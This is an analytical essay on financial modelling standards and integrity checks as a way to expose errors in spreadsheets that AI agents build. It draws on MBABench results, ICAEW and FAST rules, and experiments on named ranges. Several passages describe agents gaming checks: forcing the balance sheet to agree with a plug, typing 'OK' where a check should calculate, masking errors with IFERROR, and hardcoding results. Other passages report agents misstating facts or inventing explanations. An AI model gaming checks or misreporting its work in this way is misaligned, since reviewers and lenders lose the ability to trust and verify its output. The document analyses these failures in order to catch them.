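# Financial modelling standards and integrity checks as safeguards against errors by AI agents

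## Financial models, the agents that build them, and the argument for conventions

A financial model is a spreadsheet workbook that projects a business's income, balance sheet and cash from stated assumptions. Investors use models to decide what to pay for a company, and lenders use them to judge whether a borrower can repay. Because a mistake in a model can affect these decisions, accountants and modelling firms have written conventions for building models, such as separating assumptions from calculations, using one formula across each row, keeping signs and units consistent, and including checks that the statements agree. AI agents now build whole models from a written request, and many of their mistakes leave a workbook that looks finished. If agents had to follow these conventions, would people be able to see their errors and verify their work?

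The *Financial Modelling Code* (2024) of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) defines a financial model more narrowly, as a set of calculations over time, inside a spreadsheet, that turns one or more sets of inputs into a forecast. An input is a number that the modeller enters, such as a growth rate, rather than one the workbook calculates. ICAEW's modelling committee acknowledges in *Intro to financial modelling part 1* that this definition is not universal, since people also use the term for banks' capital pricing tools and even timetabling software. The committee says the purpose of a model is to calculate financial outcomes and communicate them to stakeholders.

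A financial model has to be clear as well as correct, because other people will review and change it. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents on whole financial workbooks, describes how this usually happens at a private equity firm. An analyst builds a model to help decide whether to buy a company, then managers and vice-presidents review and edit it, followed by the client's analysts. These reviewers dispute the assumptions, type in others (3% growth in place of 5%, say) and expect the rest of the workbook to update. One task in the benchmark, from a 2015 modelling competition, asks for a model of the purchase of a fictional company called Macrohard, including the buyer's return over ten years. The size of the workbooks makes review harder, since the benchmark's reference solutions contain a median of 933 function calls and a mean of 43,391, and few reviewers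 will read even 933 one at a time.

### The three statements

A model of a whole company usually forecasts three statements, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) explains for new investors. The income statement starts with revenue for a period, subtracts operating costs, depreciation (the cost of long-lived assets, spread over the years they are used), interest and tax, and ends with profit.

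The balance sheet lists what a company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on a single date. Equity is what would remain for the owners if the company sold the assets and paid the liabilities, so assets always equal liabilities plus equity.

The cash flow statement covers the same period as the income statement and explains why cash changed. It starts from profit and adds back depreciation, because no cash leaves the company when a machine wears out. It then adjusts for items such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. It also includes money the company spent on long-term assets, borrowed, repaid or raised from shareholders. The SEC counts a fourth statement, for changes in equity, which modellers often reduce to a few supporting rows.

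*How the 3 Financial Statements are Linked*, a guide from the training company Corporate Finance Institute, explains that profit flows from the income statement into the balance sheet and the cash flow statement, and that capital spending and depreciation change the fixed assets. Opening cash plus the year's cash flows gives the closing cash on the balance sheet.

One year at a small company is enough to show all of this. The company starts with cash of 100, receivables (money that customers owe it) of 50 and fixed assets of 150. It has debt of 100 and equity of 200. During the year it earns revenue of 500, pays no tax, spends 30 on new fixed assets and repays 20 of debt. Interest is 5% of opening debt, and closing receivables are 12% of revenue.

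| Income statement | | Cash flow statement | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | Profit | 80 |
| Less operating costs | 400 | Plus depreciation | 15 |
| Less depreciation | 15 | Less increase in receivables | 10 |
| Less interest (5% × 100) | 5 | Less capital spending | 30 |
| | | Less debt repaid | 20 |
| Profit | 80 | Change in cash | 35 |

| Balance sheet | Opening | Change | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
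| Cash | 100 | +35 | 135 |
| Receivables (12% × 500) | 50 | +10 | 60 |
| Fixed assets | 150 | +30 − 15 | 165 |
| Total assets | 300 | | 360 |
| Debt | 100 | −20 | 80 |
| Equity | 200 | +80 | 280 |
| Total debt and equity | 300 | | 360 |

Both sides total 360 because every event changes two entries. The capital spending takes 30 out of cash and adds 30 to fixed assets. Depreciation takes 15 off fixed assets and, by reducing profit, 15 off equity. Customers' unpaid bills grew by 10, which is revenue the company has booked but not yet received in cash. The match is evidence of sound arithmetic only if the 135 of cash comes from the cash flow statement, because anyone can make the two sides agree by setting cash to whatever amount is missing.

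In a workbook, each later year is one column further right, and each balance usually sits in a corkscrew, a block that runs from opening balance through additions and reductions to closing balance. For fixed assets, an opening balance of 150 plus additions of 30 less reductions of 15 gives a closing balance of 165, which becomes the next column's opening balance. The cells hold live formulas, which recalculate when an input changes. A hardcoded number is a value typed where a formula or a reference to an input should be.

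### How an agent fills the cells

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a harness. The model chooses an action, such as running a script or editing a cell, and the harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. Yen and colleagues tested three kinds of agent: products with a graphical interface, including Excel add-ins; AI companies' coding tools; and models running in a harness the researchers wrote. The same model can be used in all three, and it produced much better workbooks in the companies' own harnesses than in the researchers'.

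Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, supplies a file of instructions for spreadsheet work called *XLSX*, which is the clearest example of the coding route. The agent writes a Python program that uses the openpyxl library to put each formula into its cell as text, for instance `=SUM(B2:B9)`. The file then holds formulas but no results. A second script opens the file in LibreOffice, a free spreadsheet program, which computes every formula and saves the results. The script then returns a list of the cells that contain errors such as #NAME? or #VALUE!. The agent repairs those cells and reruns the script until the list is empty.

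This route makes it easy to introduce hardcoded numbers. A Python program can add up a column and write the total into the cell as a fixed number, which looks the same as the result of a formula. Anthropic's instructions forbid this. The library can load a workbook's formulas or its last computed results, but not both at once, and the instructions also warn that an agent that loads the results and then saves the file permanently replaces every formula with a fixed number.

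Anthropic tells the agent that an empty error list has a narrow meaning: "A green recalc proves your formulas evaluate, not that they are right." A sum that starts one row too low, for example, evaluates without an error. Some newer Excel functions fill only the first cell of their range when an agent writes them this way, and the script still reports no errors.

An add-in lets the agent work inside the open workbook. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* describes a panel in Excel where the user types a request, such as building a three-statement model from a trial balance (a list of a company's account balances). The agent edits cells, and the cells that depend on them recompute. According to Anthropic, the add-in highlights every cell it updates and links its explanations to the cells they cite. This helps a person follow a few edits more than it helps with a new workbook, where every cell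 is an update. Anthropic does not recommend the add-in for final client deliverables without human review, or for audit-critical calculations without verification.

### What practitioners reported in 2026

Ian Schnoor directs the Financial Modeling Institute, which examines and accredits modellers. In *Augmenting Financial Modelling with AI*, produced for a May 2026 webinar, he attributes five behaviours to every agentic tool so far. They take shortcuts, write formulas that are more complex than necessary, write formulas that do not adapt when something changes, give different answers to the same problem, and are "extremely overconfident". He is not sceptical of the tools, however, and says the first one that could build a strong model appeared in February 2026.

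ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) gives Schnoor's examples. Agents insert "dead numbers" where a formula should be, and AI is "notorious for changing formulas as it goes across a forecast". A balance sheet may balance only because of a plug, a figure inserted to force agreement. Schnoor also recalls asking an AI whether a workbook had links to other files. It answered wrongly, then apologised when he pointed to the links. He advises reviewers to ask the agent and then look for themselves.

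The article ends with a thirteen-item review checklist drawn from his advice. The table sorts the items by what a reviewer needs to check each one.

| Item on Schnoor's checklist | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Cover, summary, assumptions, scenarios and schedules are all present | The workbook |
| No hidden sheets, rows or columns | The workbook |
| No unintended links to other files | The workbook |
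| Inputs and outputs are clearly distinct | The workbook |
| No hardcoded numbers inside formulas | The workbook |
| Formulas stay the same across months or years | The workbook |
| No overlong formulas in the key statements | The workbook |
| The balance sheet balances without a plug | The workbook |
| Internal checks exist and work in every forecast period | The workbook |
| Debt schedules are complete and debt does not go negative by mistake | The workbook and the loan terms |
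| Major assets and liabilities go negative only for a valid reason | Knowledge of the business |
| Depreciation is reasonable and does not exceed what there is to depreciate | Knowledge of the assets |
| The forecast respects capacity and other operating limits | Knowledge of the business |

Software could handle much of the upper part of the table. The last rows require a sense check, which compares a result with what is plausible or known from outside the model, and layout conventions do not supply that knowledge.

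Schnoor's account is testimony, with no count of workbooks and no comparison with the errors of human modellers, and his institute sells accreditation in the skill that he says people still need. His claim about hardcoding, at least, has support from MBABench. Experts who inspected its workbooks found that the Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with ChatGPT Pro, tended to enter typed values where formulas belonged. The values were usually right, so Yen and colleagues suspected that the agents had calculated them elsewhere.

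### Correct, visible, verifiable

A financial model is correct if its inputs match their sources and its formulas express the right relations. Its errors are visible if a reader can notice them. It is verifiable if someone can test it without rebuilding it. Two workbooks from MBABench, both built by the web version of Claude, show that a workbook can do well on one of these properties and badly on another.

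One task was a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows. The agent computed the results outside the spreadsheet and pasted them in. The numbers were right, but to test them, a reviewer would have had to rebuild the simulation. In the other task, the agent had to total a company's earnings over the previous four quarters, but its formula's range was off by one. Neighbouring quarters had similar values, so the answer happened to match the expected one and would have passed a comparison with the answer key. But the formula was visible in the spreadsheet, and the language model that Yen and colleagues used as a judge found the error by examining the formula's logic. The researchers picked out both cases as notable, so the cases don't show how common such problems are.

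Suppose that an agent building the small company's model swaps two digits and enters receivables as 21% of revenue instead of 12%. Closing receivables become 105 and cash falls to 90. Total assets are still 360, and nothing on the statements looks wrong. If the 21% is in a labelled input cell, a reviewer with the source document can find the mistake by comparing one number. If the agent has typed 105 into the balance sheet, the reviewer must first work out that it was calculated as a percentage of revenue, and which percentage was used.

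When a bank asks an agent to forecast a borrower's next five years, there is no reference solution to compare the forecast with, as there is in a benchmark, so the bank has to rely on what people can see and test in the workbook.

### The argument for conventions

The case for holding agents to the conventions rests on four premises.

1. The agent follows the conventions in substance.
2. An error then breaks a pattern or an identity.
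3. A check that the agent cannot satisfy in another way reports the break.
4. Someone acts on the report.

For example, suppose the agent leaves the increase in receivables out of the cash flow statement. Closing cash comes out at 145, so assets total 370 against 360 of debt and equity. The workbook has a balance check that tests whether these two totals are equal. This is an integrity check, a formula that tests a relation that must hold, and it shows a difference of 10. A reviewer looks for an item that changed by 10 and finds the receivables. An error can go undetected if any one of the argument's premises fails.

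An agent can make a workbook look right without following the conventions in substance, for example by colouring cells as inputs that no formula uses, or by typing "OK" where a check should calculate it. ICAEW warns that its Code is not meant as a tick-box compliance tool. Instructions may help. In *Using the Claude add-in for Excel*, a consultant's account of his own trials, Stirk (2026) reports that prompts citing ICAEW's spreadsheet principles produced models that were easier to review and trust, though he presents this as early observation and gives no counts. Asking for balance checks also improved his results, but circular references (formulas that depend on their own result) still appeared in complex workbooks, and Claude sometimes failed to fix them or invented an explanation. Nous Research takes a similar approach in *excel-author*, an instruction file adapted from Anthropic's, where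 it directs agents to follow bankers' conventions so that someone other than the builder can review the model.

Many errors violate no check or convention. The 21% rate is consistent with every balance sheet identity, and an agent that copies a wrong formula across ten years still follows row consistency, the rule that one formula fills the whole row.

Agents seem to me to differ most from a careful human modeller on the premise about checks, because the same agent often writes both the model and its tests. An agent told to make every check pass can do so with a plug. For example, adding "other liabilities" of 10 to the faulty workbook makes both sides total 370. Anthropic's rule that no workbook may ship with formula errors has a similar gap. Excel's IFERROR function replaces an error with any value the author chooses, so a workbook can show no errors even when the formulas underneath are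 wrong.

Error reports also help only if someone reads them. Anthropic's recalculation script signals success when it finishes, even if it has found errors, and the instructions warn the agent not to take that signal to mean the workbook is clean. An automated process that looked only at the signal would carry on despite the errors, as would a hurried manager who never opened the sheet where a check shows "fail".

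Verifiability depends less on these safeguards than visibility does. If a workbook has live formulas and labelled inputs, a reviewer can run a flex test even without built-in checks, changing an input to see whether the outputs move as they should. In the example, raising revenue from 500 to 600 should raise receivables from 60 to 72. If receivables stay at 60, the reviewer has found a hardcoded number in a few seconds, but somebody still has to make the change and know what to expect.

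## What the modelling standards require and where they disagree

A reviewer can test an unfamiliar workbook faster if its author followed rules the reviewer already knows. Modelling firms, professional bodies and government departments have published such rules. Their standards agree on most points, but an agent told only to "follow best practice" could satisfy one standard and break another.

### The FAST Standard

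The FAST Standard Organisation's *The FAST Standard* (2019) is a free set of 108 numbered rules for designing financial models in Excel. The organisation is a non-profit company registered in the UK, and firms that support the rules sign up as signatories. It presents the rules as lessons from practitioners' experience and cites no experiments. The rules cover spreadsheet design but not version control or testing, though the organisation encourages modellers to think about both.

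FAST stands for flexible, appropriate, structured and transparent. A flexible model lets users run scenarios now and lets other modellers adapt it later. The organisation thinks flexibility comes from simplicity and warns against building in a switch for every eventuality. An appropriate model reflects the main business assumptions without needless detail. If a model has an elaborate tax calculation but its revenue forecast is guesswork, readers may think both are equally certain. A structured model has the same layout throughout, so its logic stays intact when the author changes. A transparent model uses short formulas that people who aren't modellers can understand.

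Appropriateness may be the hardest of these to get from an agent. An agent can add in seconds forty rows of tax detail that would take a person hours, and a check of formulas or layout would not show that the rows were unnecessary.

The organisation compares modelling to writing a book, with worksheets as chapters, blocks of calculations as paragraphs and rows as sentences. Modellers group sheets into four types (rule 1.01-01): foundation sheets for inputs and timing, workings for calculations, presentation sheets for statements and charts, and control sheets for checks and the table of contents. Every sheet should share one timeline (1.01-03), so that column J, for example, is 2028 on every sheet. Modellers should also "calculate only once" (1.01-07), linking any later use of a figure back to the cell where it was calculated.

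Within a worksheet, each calculation gets its own block (2.02-01). The upper rows of the block are links that bring in the ingredients, and the last row does the calculation. This is the block for the small company's receivables if revenue grows from 500 to 600 in the second year:

| Label | Constant | Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables rate | 12% | of revenue | | |
| Revenue | | $ | 500 | 600 |
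| Receivables balance | | $ | 60 | 72 |

The 12% links to the input sheet, and the revenue figures link to the block that calculated them. The last row multiplies the two with one formula copied across. The ingredients' labels are also links, which the FAST Standard Organisation calls live labelling. If an agent linked the second row to operating costs by mistake, the label would change to "Operating costs", and a reviewer would see the wrong ingredient without opening the formula. If the agent had typed the label by hand, it would still be "Revenue", and the mistake would be much harder to see.

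The rule "Make only two columns matter" (2.01-03) follows from this layout. As long as one formula fills each row, a reviewer needs to read only the column of constants and the first period. Balances go in corkscrews (2.02-05), and a master flag stays visible as the user scrolls (2.03-05).

The organisation distinguishes a check, which fails only if the model's logic is wrong, from an alert, which flags a problem with the business, such as cash falling below a required level. An agent told to clear every warning might change the forecast to remove an alert that the lender needed to see.

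Most of the rules for a single row concern its formula. The organisation states row consistency as "Formulas must be consistent" (3.02-01). No formula should be longer than the modeller's thumb (3.03-01) or take more than 24 seconds to explain (3.03-02), and modellers should never put one IF function inside another (3.03-07). Formulas should not contain business assumptions such as an inflation rate, but they may contain universal constants such as 12 months in a year (3.04-01).

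In Excel, modellers should not merge cells (4.02-02) and should avoid the OFFSET and INDIRECT functions (4.01-03), since Excel's tracing arrows don't show directly which cells those functions depend on. Rule 4.01-02 is "Do not use the NPV function – ever". NPV converts future cash into its value today, and it always discounts the first amount by one full period. At a rate of 10%, it values a payment of 110 at 100, even if the payment arrives on the valuation date and is worth the full 110.

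Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, describe the same trap in a task from MBABench-2.0, their successor to MBABench. The task asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027, but NPV gives the value on 31 December 2026. That value leaves out 201 days of growth but still looks reasonable.

In the 2019 version of FAST, the sections on macros and on restricting what users can type into cells are placeholders, as is the appendix on formatting. The standard specifies red text for rows that other sheets use and blue text for rows that come from other sheets (1.01-06), but no colour for inputs. Bankers commonly use blue for typed inputs, so a reviewer from a bank could mistake imported rows for inputs in a workbook that follows FAST.

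### The ICAEW Code and other published standards

ICAEW's *Improve your financial modelling practice* (2018) explains that the institute wrote its Code because the many existing standards were often "overly prescriptive or organisation-specific" and people who commissioned models struggled to say what they wanted. The institute's Excel community took about half a dozen methodologies and kept what they had in common. For the 2024 edition, ICAEW cites a review of seven methodologies and advice from more than a dozen organisations.

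The Code lists recommended and discouraged approaches, and some of the recommended ones are alternatives that can't all be used in the same model. ICAEW is also wary of numerical limits. It notes that modellers sometimes use the thumb rule, but that some calculations are easier to follow when they break it.

*Financial modelling* (Hynd, 2016), also written for ICAEW, is a longer guideline for company transactions. Hynd reported "increasing convergence among practitioners" on good practice. ICAEW says the guideline conforms to the Code.

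Other standards are older than the Code. Better Solutions' *Financial Modelling*, a short page on an Excel reference site, dates Best Practice Modelling to 2002, SMART to 2005 and FAST to 2011. It links SMART to the firms Mazars and Corality, and Best Practice Modelling to the software company Modano. Mazars and Modano both support the ICAEW Code, so the Code has backing from firms linked to two of the older standards. Best Practice Modelling adds detailed rules for naming cells, including a list of prefixes for different types of name.

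Many headings in the UK government's *SCM Technical Build Guidance* (2021) closely match FAST rules, including those on keeping formulas consistent, signposting temporary code and avoiding the NPV, OFFSET and INDIRECT functions. Another heading, "Avoid Blanket Wraps", presumably warns against wrapping every formula in a function such as IFERROR.

*Workbook worksheets and formula design*, from the UK Department for Education's Analytical Services, recommends automatic checks wherever possible, perhaps collected on a single sheet.

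This table sets out the common core, with the details on which FAST and the Code differ.

| Convention | FAST Standard Organisation | ICAEW |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs, calculations and outputs | Group sheets by type | Use separate sheets or marked sections of one sheet |
| One formula per row | Always, except in marked temporary code | Always, though the first period may occasionally differ if clearly marked |
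| Short formulas | No longer than a thumb, and explicable in 24 seconds | Split complex calculations into stages, with no fixed limit |
| Labelled units | On every row, though the model's main currency can go in the header | Clear for every value |
| Stated signs | Positive on workings; outflows negative on presentation sheets | Any simple convention, stated on each row |
| Checks | A master flag at the top of the sheet | Consider checks in every section, allow for rounding, and show a master flag on all sheets |

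### Signs, formats, hidden rows and loops

The two standards conflict on sign conventions. Under FAST, the small company's operating costs would appear as 400 on the workings sheet and as −400 in the income statement. ICAEW accepts either convention but tells modellers to use the same one throughout the model, "even in different parts". A workbook that follows FAST therefore departs from the Code, although it could label the sign change on each row.

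The standards leave number formats mostly open. FAST suggests, for example, four decimals for factors and none for money, and ICAEW asks for formats that show what kind of number a cell holds. Neither specifies whether a loss of 20 should appear as −20 or as (20).

The FAST Standard Organisation says modellers should not hide anything (2.01-08) and should generally avoid Excel's outline feature, which folds away groups of rows. ICAEW also discourages hidden rows but recommends folding for detail that a reader may want to skip. The Department for Education's analysts allow hidden rows while a model is in development, but not once its builders share it.

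All the standards advise against circular references, but they suggest different alternatives. FAST rules out releasing a model with a deliberate loop (1.01-11). Instead, the modeller sets a value, such as the amount of debt, and adds a test that shows when it is too small. ICAEW's options include algebra, a simplifying assumption, and Excel's Goal Seek tool, which searches for the input that produces a chosen result. Modellers who use Goal Seek should warn readers that the values may be out of date.

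The choice of method can change the numbers. Suppose the small company used all the cash it generated in the year to repay debt, and paid 5% interest on the average of its opening and closing debt. Interest and the repayment would then depend on each other. The company has 60 of cash before interest, so the repayment is 60 minus interest. Interest is 5% of the average debt, or 5 minus 2.5% of the repayment. Solving the two equations gives a repayment of 56.41 and interest of 3.59.

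Charging interest on opening debt instead would remove the loop and give interest of 5 and a repayment of 55. Two agents could both follow ICAEW's advice and report different figures without either making a modelling error.

A task in MBABench-2.0 has a loop that is harder to simplify away. The company's value depends on a discount rate, which in turn depends on the company's value. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of an agent that guesses a value of $60 million, calculates $80 million from it and reports the $80 million without recalculating the rate.

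### Links or names

The standards disagree most sharply about named ranges, an Excel feature that lets a modeller name a cell or group of cells and use the name in formulas. *Good practice for Excel based modelling*, from the Department for Education's Analytical Services, recommends them because =PRICE\*VAT is easier to understand than =A1\*B1. The 2021 government guide has the heading "Use Named Ranges Cautiously", while FAST rule 3.03-08 is "Do not use Excel Names". ICAEW considers both using and avoiding names effective, as long as any names are meaningful and easy to tell apart.

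The FAST Standard Organisation objects to named ranges because a formula containing a name doesn't show which cells the name covers. A reader has to open Excel's Name Manager to find out. The name can also stop matching the row's label as people edit the model, and then it misleads readers. The organisation lists six exceptions, including macros, links to other files, and the tolerance used in error checks.

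Names and repeated links both let a formula use a number from another sheet. FAST modellers use a link to bring the number next to the formula, as in the receivables block. This adds rows, but the FAST Standard allows modellers to "proliferate links" (1.01-05), provided that each one points to the original source and never to another link (3.06-02). Names avoid the extra rows, but readers can't see the formula's ingredients beside its result.

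Operis, a London consultancy, bases its whole method on named ranges, but its software can also replace the names with ordinary cell references for checking. An Operis representative contributed to the ICAEW Code, which may be one reason the Code allows both approaches.

MBABench-2.0's Single date driver criterion requires one clearly labelled date to drive every period in the model, so that an analyst can move the whole timeline by changing one cell. In Poeltl and colleagues' example, that cell is named ValDate, and the periods and discounting on the valuation sheet depend on it. The criterion's purpose fits FAST well, but naming the cell probably doesn't. A FAST modeller would link the date into the valuation sheet and label it there, unless one of FAST's exceptions applied. A FAST reviewer would fault an agent that picked up the habit of naming cells from this example.

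### Experiments on named ranges

McKeever, McDaid and Bishop (2009) found plenty of advice to use named ranges but no experiments behind it, so they tested whether names help. In *An Exploratory Analysis of the Impact of Named Ranges*, they gave 21 computing students a workbook that used names in every formula and contained 42 planted errors, and asked them to correct any errors they found. They compared the results with those of 34 accounting and finance students who had earlier worked on the same workbook without names.

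The students with names corrected 47% of the errors, while the others corrected 58%. The gap came almost entirely from errors in formulas, where the figures were 44% and 63%. The groups did about equally well on errors such as mistyped data.

One planted formula, =EnglebertPayRate\*DanielsRegularHours, multiplied one employee's pay rate by another's hours. Only 14% of the students who saw names in the formula corrected it, compared with 65% of those who saw cell references. This is surprising, since names should make this mistake obvious. The researchers suspect that the students saw a first name that looked right and stopped reading.

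Range names did help with one error that is common in agents' work, a typed number in place of a formula. Students whose spreadsheets used range names did 23 percentage points better on this error. McKeever and colleagues think the number stood out because it contained no names.

This comparison was weak because the two groups came from different courses and the workbook contained 152 range names, many of them long. McKeever and McDaid (2010) therefore ran a controlled version, reported in *How do Range Names Hinder Novice Debugging Performance?*. They cut the names to 12 and randomly assigned 29 students to a workbook with or without them. Students whose workbook had names corrected 59% of the 38 errors, and the others corrected 66%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05, one-sided).

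The students whose sheet used names also did worse on formulas without names, correcting 71% of those errors while the control group corrected 83%. The researchers take this as a sign that names distract people from the rest of the sheet. But with so few students, the control group may have happened to be better at formulas.

McKeever and McDaid (2011), in *Effect of Range Naming Conventions on Reliability and Development Time*, had 32 students each write twelve sum formulas, half with range names and half with cell references. The students got 22 of the 192 formulas with names wrong, compared with 10 of the 192 with cell references (the paper's text gives 9). The formulas with names took longer to write.

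The students made no mistakes with names when each name began with a different word. When the names followed no convention, the students got six formulas wrong, compared with one when they used cell references. This fits ICAEW's advice that names should be easy to tell apart.

I think these results give FAST's rule modest support. The participants were students working on simple sheets, so McKeever and McDaid go further than their evidence when they recommend eliminating range names "unless absolutely necessary". Professionals who use range names every day might do better.

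Many reviewers would have little practice with names, however. McKeever and colleagues also examined a public collection of about 4,500 real spreadsheets and found that roughly half contained names, but only 2% of those used them in formulas.

The findings apply more to the people who review an agent's workbook than to the agent. An agent can quickly look up what a name refers to, and it could produce a name-free copy of the workbook for the reviewer, as Operis's software does.

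### Why a checker needs one target

For people, many of these choices are close to matters of taste. The FAST Standard Organisation attaches no "philosophical importance" to its colours and wants modellers to use the same ones only so that they can read each other's work. It takes no position on capital letters in labels, except that a modeller should pick a style and keep to it. A human reviewer can usually work out the author's conventions from the first sheet or two, or ask.

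Software that checks an agent's workbook needs a fixed sign convention to identify which cell is wrong. Suppose an agent enters operating costs as 400 and calculates profit by adding the column, so that costs increase profit. If the firm requires costs to be positive on workings sheets, the checker can report that the formula is wrong, and if it requires them to be negative, the checker can report that the input is wrong. If the firm allows either convention, the checker can report only that the input and the formula are inconsistent, and an agent that tries to repair the model has to guess which one to change.

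Poeltl and colleagues therefore give every agent the same house standards, which fix the choices that public codes leave open. They argue that it would be unfair to penalise an agent for breaking a convention it could not infer, and that verdicts are easier to compare when the judge doesn't have to decide whether an alternative is acceptable.

A simple script can't always check a convention, even a fixed one. MBABench-2.0 grades only 20 of its 129 criteria with fixed rules and uses a language model to judge the other 109. A script can count merged cells, but it can't easily tell whether a label is clear. Even finding the units takes some judgement, because they may be one to three cells away from the numbers they describe.

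Some of FAST's wording would be hard for a checker to apply. The rule against NPV includes the word "ever", but the text under it allows modellers to use the function "very intelligently" in some models. FAST counts a formula such as =1500/12 as an input because it refers to no other cell, but a script that treats everything after an equals sign as a calculation would misclassify it.

The organisation also accepts that modellers will break its rules, as long as they do so consciously and can justify it. Experienced people can use that freedom well, but an agent can write a plausible justification for any breach, so a checker could have no rules left to enforce.

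A firm that wanted its agents to follow FAST would have to rewrite parts of it. It would need to replace the thumb-length limit on formulas with a character limit, decide whether the NPV function is ever allowed, and choose a colour for inputs. It could then delete the standard's exceptions, or require the agent to record each one it uses beside the relevant row so that a reviewer can see how often the agent relies on them.

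## Keeping inputs apart from calculations

To keep inputs apart from calculations, a modeller enters each assumption once, in a marked place, and uses formulas for every other number in the workbook. If an assumption appears in two places, someone can update one and forget the other. A number typed in place of a formula does not update when the assumptions behind it change.

The small company's model needs twelve inputs for its first year. Five are the opening balances of cash, receivables, fixed assets, debt and equity. Another five are the year's revenue, operating costs, depreciation, capital spending and debt repayment. The other two are the 5% interest rate and the 12% receivables rate. Everything else on the three statements is calculated from these, so a modeller who follows the rule types nothing else.

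An assumption that stays the same every year also belongs in a single cell (FAST rule 3.01-03). If an agent types the 12% into each of ten yearly columns, a reviewer who prefers 14% has to change ten cells. The FAST Standard Organisation tells modellers to group inputs first by their nature, such as actual figures and forecasts, and then by commercial area. It also asks for a comments column on the input sheet, where an agent could record the source of each number, such as a page of the annual report.

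The rule covers numbers inside formulas too. One of ICAEW's *Twenty Principles for Good Spreadsheet Practice*, described in *Developing Excel Thought Leadership* (2020), is "Never embed in a formula anything that might change or need to be changed." FAST allows universal constants in formulas, and it also lets modellers embed a number to stop people from changing it. For example, a modeller might embed the period length in a model that has columns for six-month periods and no room for shorter ones. This exception would be risky for agents, because an agent could use it to justify almost any typed number.

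Colour coding is a separate convention that labels inputs in blue and has no effect on what the workbook calculates. An agent can leave a typed number black or turn a formula blue. MBABench grades colours under formatting and typed numbers under formulas, so a workbook can pass on one and fail on the other.

### Four ways to write the same number

The small company pays interest of 5, which is 5% of its opening debt of 100. Suppose the interest rate is in cell B1 and the opening debt is in B2. An agent could fill the interest cell in at least four ways, all of which display 5. The table shows what each version displays if a reviewer raises the rate to 8%, or keeps it at 5% and raises the debt to 200.

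| Content of the interest cell | At first | Rate of 8% | Debt of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `=5%*100` | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| `=5%*B2` | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| `=B1*B2` | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Only the last cell follows the rule. The error in the third is probably the easiest to miss, because a reviewer who changes the debt sees the interest change and may assume that it also responds to the rate.

With the last formula, a rate of 8% reduces profit to 77 and closing cash to 132, but with the typed 5 they stay at 80 and 135. The balance sheet balances in both cases, at 357 and 360. A lender using the workbook with the typed 5 to find the company's closing cash at 8% would get the wrong answer with no warning.

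### What separation exposes and what it misses

Separating inputs from calculations splits a review into two jobs. The reviewer compares the inputs with their sources, which for the small company means looking up twelve numbers, and reads the formulas to check that they express the right relations. If an agent has pasted in all the results as numbers, the reviewer has no formulas to check.

Separating inputs from calculations doesn't prevent wrong assumptions, such as the 21% receivables rate in the earlier example. The outputs still update correctly when a reviewer changes the rate, so the reviewer can find the mistake only by checking the source document.

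Some assumptions never appear as numbers in input cells. For example, the small company's model charges interest on opening debt and leaves out tax. The FAST Standard Organisation asks modellers to keep a list of the model's qualifications and weaknesses, because clients who discover an undocumented assumption may think it is a serious error.

The choice of function can hide an assumption, as one MBABench task shows. The reference solution to this mortgage problem works through all 180 monthly payments. Every agent that Yen and colleagues ran on the task in their own harness instead used Excel's PMT function, which calculates a level payment for a loan with one fixed rate. PMT can take its rate from an input cell, so using it needn't break the separation rule, but the workbook then can't handle a rate that changes during the loan.

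An agent can also technically follow the rule by typing results on the input sheet. If it typed "Closing cash: 135" there, a script that searched the other sheets for typed numbers would miss it. A person reading a list of twelve inputs would probably notice that closing cash isn't an assumption, but might overlook it in a list of four hundred.

### How MBABench grades a workbook

As part of a wider assessment of whole workbooks, MBABench tests whether inputs are kept separate from calculations. Yen and colleagues, most of them at Columbia Business School, took its tasks from two competitions and a training company. In the Financial Modeling World Cup, contestants receive data and a written case. ModelOff, which ran from 2012 to 2019, was similar. The training company, Wall Street Prep, supplies partly filled workbooks that usually test one operation.

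The researchers rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 6. The task's scope and modelling difficulty each make up a third of the rating, and the finance knowledge and Excel skill it requires make up a sixth each. No task reached level 6.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges each workbook. It receives the rubric, a reference solution and the agent's workbook, and returns a pass or fail on each criterion. For a failure, it also gives the location and an explanation. The rubric has 17 criteria in three groups:

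| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final calculations, starting values, completion of the task, signs of numbers |
| Formula | Readable logic, handling of errors such as division by zero, no hardcoded values, suitable ranges, correct absolute references |
| Format | Sheet structure, readability, colours, number notation, alignment, fonts, borders, presentation of outputs |

The researchers combine the verdicts into a score out of 100, using weights that they acknowledge are subjective.

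In one of two checks on the judge, they planted errors in the reference solutions for seven tasks. The judge caught the hardcoded values in all five workbooks where they had planted some. It missed two of the four colour errors and both errors in absolute references, which use dollar signs to keep a reference fixed when someone copies the formula.

For the second check, experts graded 24 workbooks made by three agents, giving 408 verdicts. The judge agreed with 92% of them, or 88% when passes and failures are weighted equally. The weighting matters because a judge that passed almost everything could otherwise score well on a set with few failures. On hardcoded values, the judge agreed with the experts on 21 of the 24 workbooks.

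This is good enough for comparing agents, but it doesn't show that a firm could rely on such a judge to review its models, because the judge had a reference solution and a firm normally wouldn't. The 24 workbooks also came from older versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, so the judge might do better or worse on the errors of newer agents.

The highest score on the easy level 2 tasks was 92.4, by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. On level 4 tasks, which recent graduates can't do without help, the highest was 72.6, by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. These scores combine all three groups of criteria, so an agent could lose points for narrow columns as well as for typed numbers.

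### Typed numbers in agents' workbooks

The evidence on hardcoding comes mainly from the experts' inspection of individual workbooks. They found that the Excel add-ins were especially likely to type in values instead of formulas on the harder tasks. In one extreme case, Anthropic's add-in typed in an entire model. The cell for 2019 revenue, for example, contained a typed number instead of a formula multiplying the number of orders by a price.

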